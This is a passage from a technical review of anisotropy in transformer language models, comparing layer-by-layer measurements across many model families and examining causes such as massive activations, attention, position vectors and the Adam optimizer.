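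The energy test is easier to pass than these large ratios suggest. The gradient is a sum of products $\delta x^\top$, and the test measures its energy along directions in the space of $x$. Even if the error signals $\delta$ were pure noise, most of that energy would lie in the directions where the inputs vary most, which are the directions the study selected. A high ratio is consistent with the first step of the argument, but much of it results from how the test is built. Neither test measures whether sublayers add vectors along the same plane, so the claim about residual connections remains untested.

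*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* limits its analysis to small distances and early training. It states that the analysis may fail if nonlinear steps amplify the normal parts, or if normalization scales, attention patterns or late gradients reorganize the space. It also states that it does not fully explain how the loss later strengthens some directions over others, "possibly because they support clustered and linearly useful organization". This later effect of the loss is close to the influence that Mickus and colleagues had in mind. Anisotropy could therefore begin in the lower layers while the output still partly shapes its final form.

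An experiment could separate the two influences by penalizing only the last layer's offset throughout training and measuring the offsets in the layers below. If those also shrank, the output would have to be part of the cause. A tied model would be a poor choice because the penalty could act on the bottom layer through the shared matrix.

### Growing norms and early contributions

How much an early contribution matters at the top depends on what later layers add to it. When a sublayer adds $f$ to a hidden state $h$, the squared length becomes

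$$|h+f|^2 = |h|^2 + 2\,h\cdot f + |f|^2 .$$

The stream's norm grows unless $f$ points against $h$ strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes this as a geometric bias toward larger norms. Early in training, when sublayer outputs point in roughly the same direction as the embedding, the norm can grow in proportion to the number of layers. Lawson and colleagues found that the average norm increases across layers in trained Pythia models, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B.

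Growth in the hidden state's length has little direct effect on the next sublayer. A pre-norm sublayer normalizes its input first, so its output depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* points out. But growth makes it harder for later layers to change that direction. In the model from *Learning in Compact Spaces*, a layer that follows $L$ others needs an output of length about $\sqrt L$ to overwrite their combined output. Training can enlarge the weights of upper layers to compensate, but weight decay discourages this. In Llama 3.1 70B, the sublayer outputs do grow with depth, though more slowly than the residual stream.

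Whether growth erases early structure depends on the directions of the later vectors. Suppose an embedding and the 24 sublayer outputs added to it all have length 1. If the 25 vectors are perpendicular to each other, their sum has length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with the embedding. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 25 and a cosine of 1. The embedding's importance score, as defined for BERT's four terms, is 0.04 in both cases. A low score for an early term therefore does not show that its direction has disappeared, because later layers may have reinforced it.

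If later layers add variance without reinforcing an early offset, the anisotropy it causes fades. In the network that adds an offset of norm 30 in layer 1, the variance at that layer is 100 and the mean cosine is 0.9. If each of the 11 layers above adds another 100 of independent variance and no offset, the mean cosine falls to 0.43 at the top. To keep it at 0.9, those layers would have to increase the offset's norm from 30 to about 104.

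## Anisotropy measured layer by layer

Some early measurements roughly show anisotropy that is weakest near the input and rises steadily with depth, as one would expect if it spread through a transformer from the output. Most later measurements don't show this pattern.

### BERT, ELMo and GPT-2

In 2019, Ethayarajh measured the mean cosine at every layer of BERT base, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers above its input. The texts came from public sentence-similarity tasks, and each estimate used 1,000 randomly sampled words. In GPT-2, the mean cosine stayed near 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. BERT and ELMo also generally became more anisotropic toward the top, although BERT's mean cosine was much higher in layer 11 than in layer 12. ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters without using position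 or context, was the only isotropic layer in any of the models.

GPT-2's rise is more abrupt than the mean cosines make it look. When norms are similar, a mean cosine of $c$ implies that the squared offset is $c/(1-c)$ times the total variance. This ratio is 1.5 at a mean cosine of 0.6 and 99 at 0.99. The offset and the variance must therefore have stayed roughly in proportion from layer 2 to layer 8, before the offset became much larger relative to the variance in the last four layers. Equal additions to the offset at every layer would have produced a more gradual rise.

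Ethayarajh also compared occurrences of the same word in different sentences. Their cosine similarity, minus the mean cosine of random words, generally fell with depth in all three models. It was almost zero in GPT-2's last layer, where even unrelated words have a cosine close to 1. After a similar correction, a single fixed vector per word could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's hidden states at any layer. Nearly all layers were more anisotropic than the input, so Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. This would mean that anisotropy starts inside the layers and not at the output.

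Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, repeated the measurement on BERT and two Llama models, Llama 2 7B and a version pruned to 1.3 billion parameters. They sampled words from a dataset of words used in different senses. BERT's mean cosine similarity rose steadily and spiked in the last layers. In the Llama models it jumped at layer 2, fell, stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and rose toward the output. The rise toward the output would be consistent with anisotropy spreading down from the top layers, but the jump at layer 2 would not.

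### A peak in the middle of decoders

Razzhigaev and colleagues centred the hidden states and measured the share of variance in their first principal component. They compared encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), which read a whole text at once, with decoders (including GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon), which read from left to right and predict the next token. They computed the hidden states from English Wikipedia text, in batches of at least 4,096.

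In the encoders, the share was relatively even across layers. All the decoders had a bell-shaped profile that peaked in the middle layers. AIRI, a Russian research institute that took part in the study, describes the values there as close to 1. Most of the variation between hidden states in those layers must therefore lie along a single direction, since centring removes any offset the states have in common.

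Both studies include GPT-2. It is most anisotropic in the top layers by mean cosine, but in the middle layers by variance share. These results are compatible because a shared offset can grow in the last layers while the variation around it becomes more even.

A variance share near 1 also doesn't mean that hidden states differ in only one way. Variance gives great weight to distant points, so a few tokens with massive activations can supply nearly all of it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also estimated the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which points vary at close range. For each point they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In $d$ dimensions, this ratio $\mu$ should have the cumulative distribution

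$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d},$$

so the observed ratios give an estimate of $d$. The estimate uses only short distances, so one very long direction has little effect on it. Averaged over layers, the intrinsic dimension rose early in training and then declined, and AIRI reports that it never exceeded 60.

### Five model families

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann measured anisotropy in 21 decoders from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages and averaged the cosine similarity over 5,000 random pairs of tokens per layer.

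"Additive Structure in Transformers and the Spread of Anisotropy to Lower Layers" reports a mean cosine similarity above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, it rises rapidly from the input, stays on a long plateau and drops sharply in the final two layers. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reach at least 0.99. The smallest BLOOM model shows the weakest effect, peaking at 0.86 without a plateau. XGLM varies most, and XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 partway through the network, so not all of its middle layers can be above 0.85.

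A plateau near 1 can hide large changes. When the mean cosine rises from 0.98 to 0.995, the squared offset grows from 49 to 199 times the total variance. The final drop is easier to interpret, because small additions can't produce it. For the mean cosine to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, the last layers would have to shrink the offset, add variance or do both, and even the smallest sufficient change requires added vectors more than 60% as long as the hidden states. Additions this large are plausible, since the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B do add more than the layers just below them. But common software returns the last hidden state after the final normalization, and part of the drop may come from that step, because its learned scale can shrink dominant coordinates.

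The plateaus also differ in how the variance is spread. For each model, Holmström and colleagues took the layer where their measures of sharing between languages peaked, usually near the middle, and counted the components needed to explain 98% of the variance. Two were enough in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model except the smallest, which needed 20. Their procedure never reports fewer than two, so the true number could be one. Most OPT and XGLM models needed more than a thousand. So although all five families have a large common offset in the middle layers, only some also have variance concentrated in one or two directions.

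The OPT result is hard to reconcile with the bell-shaped profile. At layer 19 of OPT-6.7B, 2,144 components account for 90% of the variance and 3,477 account for 98%. Since components are ordered by size, the first can account for at most about 77%, and probably accounts for far less. Yet Razzhigaev and colleagues included OPT models among the decoders whose middle layers had anisotropy values close to 1. The two measurements used different texts, and their samples may also have contained different numbers of tokens with massive activations.

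### The effect of the sample

Meyer and Buys compared nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 30 languages. Gemma had a high mean cosine in most layers and a sharp drop in the last one. They suggest that this may reflect Gemma's normalization before and after each sublayer, which could limit how much directions change from layer to layer, and its large vocabulary, which requires more distinct final hidden states. In Llama and Qwen, languages with less training data had higher mean cosines in most layers, so a model's layer-by-layer anisotropy can vary with the text used to measure it.

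Measured anisotropy also depends on which tokens are compared. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) used only the last token of each prompt and found that the mean cosine barely changed with depth. Excluding the last layer, it was around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. The study contrasts this with earlier work in which the cosine rose through Llama's layers when both tokens came from the same prompt. Tokens from the same prompt share a context, so they can become more similar even if unrelated texts do not.

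Most of these studies therefore agree on the general shape for decoders, but their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Input embeddings of six large models

The profiles start from the input embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the embedding tables of six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters and reported the norm of the mean vector and the mean cosine without centring. If the vectors in a table have similar lengths, their length is approximately the norm of the mean divided by the square root of the mean cosine. The last column adds this estimate.

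| Model | Norm of mean vector | Mean cosine | Approximate vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.3 |

Shravan describes OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2, but has no definitive explanation for the gap. The comparison uses the norm of the mean vector, which depends on scale. Multiplying every vector in a table by 100 would make this norm 100 times larger without changing the angles between the vectors. GPT-OSS-120B's mean cosine is only 0.05, so its embeddings seem to be unusually long but not unusually similar in direction. SmolLM2, the smallest of the six models, is the outlier by mean cosine. Shravan attributes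 its high value to its small size and limited training.

Long embeddings could still affect the layers above, because their directions may persist through more layers of GPT-OSS-120B than those of short embeddings would. No layer-by-layer anisotropy measurements of the model are available to check this.

All these models except SmolLM2 start from a low mean cosine. In Qwen3, the embeddings of the 32-billion-parameter version have a mean cosine of 0.02, while the middle layers of smaller versions have mean cosines of 0.99. These figures come from different model sizes, and the embedding average counts rare tokens as much as common ones. Still, the gap is so large that the plateau is unlikely to be inherited from the embedding table. The lower layers probably add most of the offset.

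### Which models show the predicted shape

| Model | Measure | Profile from input to output |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Mean cosine | Rises, with its highest values in the last layers |
| BERT | First component's share, centred | Roughly level |
| GPT-2 | Mean cosine | Level at about 0.6, then rises steeply to almost 1 |
| GPT-2 | First component's share, centred | Peaks in the middle |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean cosine | Jumps at layer 2, falls, levels off, then rises again |
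| Llama 2 7B | First component's share, centred | Peaks in the middle |
| BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3, SmolLM3 | Mean cosine | Rises quickly, stays high, then drops sharply |
| Gemma 3 | Mean cosine | High in most layers, then drops sharply |

BERT comes closest to a steady rise in anisotropy across layers, but only when measured by mean cosine. Because BERT is also a post-norm model, the argument from additivity applies to it less directly than to most decoders. GPT-2 is most anisotropic at the top, which is consistent with the conjecture, but its rise comes late and its variance follows a different pattern. The Llama models fit the conjecture only in their upper layers.

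In many decoders, anisotropy peaks in the middle layers and then falls, leaving the output less anisotropic than the layers beneath it. This does not easily fit the idea that anisotropy spreads from the top, which should affect the layers just below the output most. The nearly isotropic output of Pythia-6.9B does not easily fit it either.

The mismatch is clearer for uneven variance, the property that Mickus and colleagues measured. None of the pretrained models in the table becomes steadily more anisotropic when measured by the first component's share of the variance. Meyer and Buys calculated IsoScore, the measure that Mickus and colleagues used, at every layer of their nine models. The differences between languages were small, but in most of the models IsoScore improved in the final layers, which means the outputs were more isotropic than the layers below them.

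### Which layers become anisotropic first

Finished models can't show which layers became anisotropic first, but checkpoints saved during training might. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* found that transformer layers tend toward anisotropy even before training.

Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted the variance share at every inner layer of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B during training. The share grew and then stabilized, but they don't say whether some layers changed before others. AIRI adds that the peak became higher as training went on.

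The checkpoint plots from Holmström and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since they show a score for how often tokens look as if they belong to another language rather than anisotropy itself. The researchers calculate this score by keeping the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fitting a Gaussian distribution to each language and counting the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. Among the finished models, all those with a high peak score needed only two components to reach 98% of the variance at the peak layer, while all those with a low one needed at least 20. A high score is therefore a rough sign that one or two directions dominate the variance.

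In SmolLM3-3B, the score was already high in roughly layers 0 to 21 at the first available checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through training. The band of high scores extended upward, to layer 29, only in the last training stage. In BLOOM-1.1B, the peak score jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The three larger BLOOM models already had a plateau in the middle layers at their earliest checkpoints, while the smallest never developed one. If the score is a good proxy, uneven variance appeared in the lower and middle layers of SmolLM3 before it spread upward, but the earliest checkpoint is too late to show where it began.

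*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* used training checkpoints to measure how closely gradients aligned with the main directions of early hidden states. The alignment was usually strongest early in training and in the lower and middle layers. The paper describes the final layers as more exposed to reshaping by the loss. Alignment does not measure how anisotropic the hidden states themselves became, and the paper treats the first 30% of training as a single phase, which is too coarse to show the order in which layers changed.

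*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared each layer's hidden states with their final form in three small Pythia models, using a dictionary of representative activations for each layer. Only the first two layers settled in the last third of training. At the next-to-last checkpoint, higher layers were further from their final form. Lower layers thus seem to finish changing first, as earlier work had found in image classifiers. But a layer that settles early could still be isotropic, so these results don't establish the order in which anisotropy appears.

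The limited evidence available somewhat favors the lower and middle layers. Answering the question directly would require measuring mean cosine and IsoScore at every layer, at many checkpoints from the first few thousand training steps.

### Why a profile cannot show the direction of spread

Even a perfect match to the predicted shape would not establish that the output caused the anisotropy. Gradients that push every layer toward the same offset could produce a steady rise, but each layer could also add an offset for a reason unrelated to the output, such as a tendency built into attention, and the finished network could be identical.

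A peak in the middle layers doesn't rule out an influence from the output either. An offset might lower the loss early in training, and the last layers might later learn to remove it while it remains in the layers below. This is more complicated than what Mickus and colleagues describe, but a profile measured after training can't rule it out.

Comparing languages is a somewhat better test. If uneven variance spread from the output to lower layers, the languages with the least even final hidden states should also have less even hidden states in lower layers. Meyer and Buys correlated IsoScore with the amount of web text available in each language.

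| Models | Correlation at 75% of depth | Correlation at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (three models) | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3 (three models) | −0.39 to 0.30 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 (three models) | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

In Llama and Qwen3, the link between scarce data and uneven variance is strong at the output and mostly weak or reversed a quarter of the way down. Gemma shows the opposite pattern. In Llama and Qwen3, then, the cause of the uneven variance at the output for languages with little data does not seem to affect lower layers in the same way. Mean cosine, however, has a correlation with data of −0.90 or stronger at every depth tested above the input in Llama 3.1 8B. The offset could therefore have a cause that acts throughout the network, but the correlations don't show where it starts.

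An intervention on one layer is more informative. Meyer and Buys penalized high cosines in only the final layer during further training on African languages, and the effect on other layers was negligible. Of the models tested, Qwen3 8B had the largest drop in the final layer's mean cosine. Its output became much less anisotropic, but the layers below stayed anisotropic. This shows that a large offset in the lower layers can persist without a matching one in the final layer.

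It doesn't show how that offset arose. Meyer and Buys started from finished models and trained for a single pass at a low learning rate. Their Hausa corpus has about 152 million words, while Qwen3's original training covered about 36 trillion tokens. The lower layers therefore had little chance to change, and changes to the last layer alone could satisfy the penalty. They also lowered anisotropy at the output, whereas the conjecture is about the effects of raising it.

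*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) fine-tuned BERT and two related encoders, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on a classification task. It used a penalty based on a variant of IsoScore to encourage or discourage isotropy across all layers at once. The penalty mainly affected the early layers, and the later layers remained highly anisotropic even when it encouraged isotropy. Mickus and colleagues would expect an anisotropic output because the task has only two labels, but the early layers could still become more isotropic.

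Feng and colleagues' results suggest a similar separation. They examined Llama models after further training that allowed attention in both directions. In the smaller model, this training raised the mean cosine at every layer. Adding contrastive learning without labels, which trains a model to tell sentences apart, lowered the mean cosine and made it trend downward in the later layers. Contrastive learning with labels produced the highest values of any version. The training objective can raise or lower anisotropy, but these comparisons don't separate its effect on the output from its effect on the layers below.

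No published study appears to have tested which direction anisotropy spreads during pretraining by controlling it at the output from the start and measuring what happens in every layer below.

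## Sources of anisotropy inside the network

Lower layers could become anisotropic even if the output had no influence on them. Researchers have traced anisotropy to self-attention, to extreme values that a few early layers write, to position vectors and to the optimizer. These explanations concern different kinds of anisotropy, so more than one can be true of the same model.

### Attention in text, speech and image models

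In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot question the argument that rare words push vectors in a shared direction. If rare words were the only cause of anisotropy, models that work with characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. They measured the mean cosine at every layer of several such models on Wikipedia text, including CharacterBERT, which builds word vectors from characters, and ByT5, which reads and writes single bytes. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that use only characters or bytes for both input and prediction seemed even more anisotropic than the others, and ByT5's decoder had extremely high mean cosines.

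This is good evidence that rare words are not the whole explanation. Uneven frequencies could still contribute, since some bytes are also far more common than others.

Speech models, which take no written words as input, were anisotropic in every layer. Results for image models were mixed. Of four vision transformers, MiT was isotropic and ViT had low mean cosines in every layer. All five convolutional networks except ResNet-50 were isotropic. Some of these networks use batch normalization, which removes a common offset by subtracting the mean, but ConvNeXt is isotropic without it.

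The comparison with convolutional networks does not cleanly isolate attention, because the groups overlap. CvT, which the study counts as convolutional, also contains attention, and MiT is a transformer, yet both are isotropic. "Inherent" is therefore too strong a word for the link between attention and anisotropy.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether the anisotropy comes from a common offset. For each model, they correlated the norm of the mean vector with the mean cosine similarity across layers. Most subword models showed a significant correlation, but GPT-2, HuBERT and most convolutional networks did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), reports the opposite pattern for vision models, with a correlation for some convolutional networks and none for vision transformers.

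Neither version of the test can settle the question. A high mean cosine always implies a shared direction, but the norm of the mean vector also depends on the lengths of a layer's vectors, which can hide the relationship.

### Attention before training

To see what the architecture does by itself, Godey and colleagues took one BERT layer with random initial weights and fed it 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings. They added the same vector to every embedding and varied that vector's norm. The outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs at every norm they tried.

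Simple arithmetic shows how attention could do this. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens and passes their vectors on unchanged. It then adds the mean vector $m$ to every token, which doubles the common offset and leaves the deviations as they were:

$$\frac{|m|^2}{V} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{|2m|^2}{V} = 4\,\frac{|m|^2}{V}.$$

If the mean cosine starts at 0.01, five such layers raise it to about 0.91. With random matrices, the added vector is roughly perpendicular to $m$, so the mean cosine grows more slowly. If the added vector is as long as $m$, the ratio doubles at each layer, and the mean cosine reaches 0.24 after five. BERT's initial weights are small, so one layer should have only a slight effect.

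The feed-forward sublayer could also be responsible. GELU returns a positive value on average when its inputs are centred on zero, so the sublayer adds a shared vector even to isotropic inputs. With BERT's usual initial weights, this alone would raise the mean cosine from 0 to about 0.01. The experiment used the whole layer, so it can't show that attention caused the increase.

*A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski et al., 2023) models tokens as particles on a sphere that attract each other through attention, with layers as time. If all the weight matrices are the identity, tokens first form clusters that last for a while, then eventually all merge into a single point. Sharper attention favours separate clusters, because each token then moves mostly toward the tokens it already resembles.

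Experiments in 2026 compared trained GPT-2 Large with a copy whose weights were random but had the same norms. In the random copy, most pairs of tokens from the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 5. Tokens in the trained model stayed much further apart, although they still formed clusters. In ALBERT, which applies one layer repeatedly, tokens collapsed together almost at once with random weights. With trained weights, they collapsed only when the model ran for many more steps than in training.

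Training therefore seems to counteract the architecture's tendency toward anisotropy, at least within a text. The conjecture instead attributes anisotropy to training for classification. But the random copies also had feed-forward sublayers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Tokens can also converge on a different point in each text, which would leave the offset of the whole layer small.

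### Queries and keys during training

An attention head compares tokens by multiplying a query vector for one token with a key vector for another. Godey and colleagues followed these vectors through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints. In almost every head, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention also became sharper in all layers during training, and remained sharpest in the first.

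They suggest that training favours sharp attention, which makes queries and keys drift and the hidden states with them. In the untrained layer, a larger common offset did make attention sharper. The way this works is less direct than the alignment of the averages suggests. Write each query as $\bar q + \delta q_i$ and each key as $\bar k + \delta k_j$, where the bars mark averages. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$, before scaling, is

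$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta q_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta k_j + \delta q_i\cdot\delta k_j .$$

The first two terms are the same for every key $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. Aligning the average query with the average key therefore does not sharpen attention. A long average query can still sharpen it through the third term, which raises the scores of the same keys for every token.

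Drifting queries also don't require drifting hidden states. The average query is $W_Q \bar x + b_Q$, where $\bar x$ is the average hidden state, so BERT can learn a large bias $b_Q$ while $\bar x$ stays small. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

### One huge value and the peak at mid-depth

Massive activations offer a better-tested explanation for the peak in many decoders' middle layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). One or two early sublayers write values in the thousands into a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually including the first. These values stay in the residual stream until late sublayers add nearly equal values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 sublayers writes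 them and the 62nd removes them. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 sublayers writes them and the 70th and 72nd remove them.

The sublayers that write them are feed-forward ones. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2 ,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ a direction shared by all these coordinates and $\lambda$ a very large number. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$. The first token usually does, because in a decoder it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. More than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when Sun and colleagues put them in first position.

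Addition then carries the values to later layers. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after the seventh layer of Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state kept nearly the same direction across layers and texts. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but mostly don't persist.

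Later layers could cancel the values sooner. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) reports that the matrices through which later sublayers read the stream barely respond to these coordinates, although every layer keeps adding something to them. Not every model removes the values at the end, either. In a pre-norm baseline in *Multi-Gate Residuals*, they keep rising before the output.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one sufficiently long vector must dominate the spectrum. Let $M$ be the first token's squared norm, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, and $c = M/R$. Without centring, the share of the first singular direction satisfies

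$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. Suppose a text has 500 tokens. The first has norm 1,000, and the others have norm 10 and evenly spread directions. Then $c$ is about 20, and the first direction has at least 95% of the total.

Centring hardly changes this result, because over many such texts the first tokens move the mean by only about 2. The first principal component still has 95% of the variance. But the mean cosine between random tokens is almost zero, because nearly every pair consists of two ordinary tokens. Massive activations can therefore explain a peak in the variance share like the one Razzhigaev and colleagues found. They can't explain the plateaus of high mean cosine that Holmström and colleagues found, which require an offset that ordinary tokens share.

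Attention might supply such an offset, though probably only a small one in any one layer. Many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, so nearly every other token receives the vectors the first token passes on. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe these vectors as close to zero.

They confirmed the link to uneven variance by removing what the first feed-forward sublayer in Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, instead of growing to about a hundred times theirs. The entropy of the spectrum, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Changing one early addition therefore altered the geometry of the layers above it, which is direct evidence that anisotropy spreads upward.

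The peak can end without cancellation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's norm levels off or falls in late layers while the other tokens' norms rise sharply. If the 499 ordinary tokens in the example grew to norm 500, the first token's direction would account for less than 1% of the variance even if that token's norm stayed at 1,000.

Models don't seem to need massive activations to predict well. Sun and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens each.

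| Variant | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each sublayer | 9.8 | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |

Models with very different inner activations can therefore predict about equally well, so the need to predict well does not determine this kind of anisotropy. The results also show that weight decay restrains massive activations. The subtitle of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* refers to "weight-decay-driven growth", but its experiments also support a restraining effect, since the overall scale of activations kept rising when training continued without weight decay.

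### Compression at the residual additions

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured entropy after each step inside a transformer layer. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers were only mildly compressed before the residual addition, but entropy dropped markedly after it. They infer that residual connections remove information, somewhat like a noise filter.

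Massive activations suggest a simpler explanation, in which the compression is real but comes from an earlier layer. In a middle layer, the residual stream already contains the huge values, and the new sublayer output is small by comparison. That output has a fairly even spectrum when measured alone. Adding it to the stream brings the first token's huge vector back into the measurement, so entropy falls even though the addition hasn't filtered anything. Normalization raises entropy because it gives all token vectors similar lengths, which stops the first from dominating.

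The pattern across models fits this account. Skean and colleagues found a deep mid-layer dip in Pythia, which processes text from left to right, but not in BERT, which processes it in both directions. Among the vision transformers, only AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, had the dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes it. In autoregressive models, the first token attends only to itself, which makes it a reliable site for massive activations.

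### Position vectors carried upward

BERT adds a learned position vector to each word vector at the input. If the position vectors have a non-zero mean, that mean becomes part of the common offset before the first layer. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) traces coordinates with consistently large values in BERT and RoBERTa to position vectors and layer normalization, and identifies these coordinates as a major cause of the models' anisotropy.

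This explanation does not apply to Llama, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside each attention head rather than adding position vectors to the residual stream. Position still matters in Llama through the first token's massive activations, but these mainly affect the variance.

### Adam and privileged coordinates

Large values tend to sit in individual coordinates, which is surprising. Rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give the same model apart from small effects of normalization. A strong direction should therefore usually be spread over many coordinates.

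In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks this symmetry in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had extreme values. To measure the effect without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which indicates how often values fall far from the mean. A vector with no preferred coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, but the kurtosis of the model's hidden states was far higher.

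Replacing layer normalization with a version that treats all coordinates alike did not remove the extreme values. They then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the sublayers. This model predicted equally well, and the kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3. When they rotated the vectors back into the coordinates that the sublayers use, the extreme values reappeared. These results make limited numerical precision an unlikely cause. The main remaining candidate is Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately.

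Elhage and colleagues call this conclusion provisional because they did not train a model with another optimizer. Later work supports it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on a trillion tokens without Adam, and that did not develop the usual outliers.

Preferred coordinates are separate from anisotropy, however, because rotating the vectors changes their kurtosis but not their anisotropy. Adam's role here explains why a dominant direction lines up with a coordinate, as in Timkey and van Schijndel's rogue dimensions, but not why a dominant direction exists. Adam also creates an offset in output word vectors, which is a separate effect.

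### Which causes act from the bottom up

| Cause | Main effect | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Position vectors | Common offset | The input, in models that add them |
| Massive activations | One or two directions with most of the variance | One or a few early layers |
| Averaging by attention | Common offset within a text | Every attention sublayer |
| Drift of queries and keys | Possibly a common offset | Attention sublayers, during training |
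| Adam | Large values in single coordinates | Weights throughout the network |

The residual sum carries position vectors and massive activations from low layers to higher ones, so their effect spreads upward. The effect of attention averaging also grows with depth, because each layer strengthens the offset it receives. BERT's learned biases are added at every layer and accumulate in the same way. Adam's effect doesn't start at one end of the network and spread to the other, because Adam updates all layers at once.

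The lower layers still depend on the output during training, because the weights that produce massive activations are trained by gradients that start at the loss. But these causes of anisotropy do not require anisotropy at the output. In some models, the last layers even cancel the massive activations that the first layers added.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a state that they update from token to token. Their layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so measuring anisotropy in that stream can test whether addition is enough to produce it without attention.

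Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B, and FalconMamba-7B with Falcon-7B, on about 500,000 tokens. The state-space models had higher IsoScores than the transformers, and their first principal component held a smaller share of the variance. The residual sum alone therefore does not produce the uneven variance of transformers.

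The paper also examined Jamba2, which combines attention and Mamba layers. The first component's share rose at each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed. This suggests that attention is responsible for the rise, although the layers also differ in what they have learned. According to one sentence in the paper, IsoScore rises at the attention layers too, but this is probably a slip, because a higher IsoScore would mean more even variance.

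Massive activations might account for much of the difference. The sample came from 1,500 texts, so first tokens made up about 0.3% of it. In the earlier example, 0.2% was enough to give one direction 95% of the variance. Repeating the comparison without first tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

*Lost in State Space* reports a mean cosine of almost 1 for Mamba, but this need not contradict these findings. That figure describes the state that Mamba carries along the text, not the residual stream that runs up through its layers. Mean cosine also reflects the common offset, which does not affect IsoScore, so even the same vectors could score high on both measures, as Cloud A does.

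The paper's figures for averaged token outputs are harder to reconcile. The mean cosine between these outputs was 0.453 for ten unrelated sentences but 0.9966 for 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity test. Many of those pairs have related meanings, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

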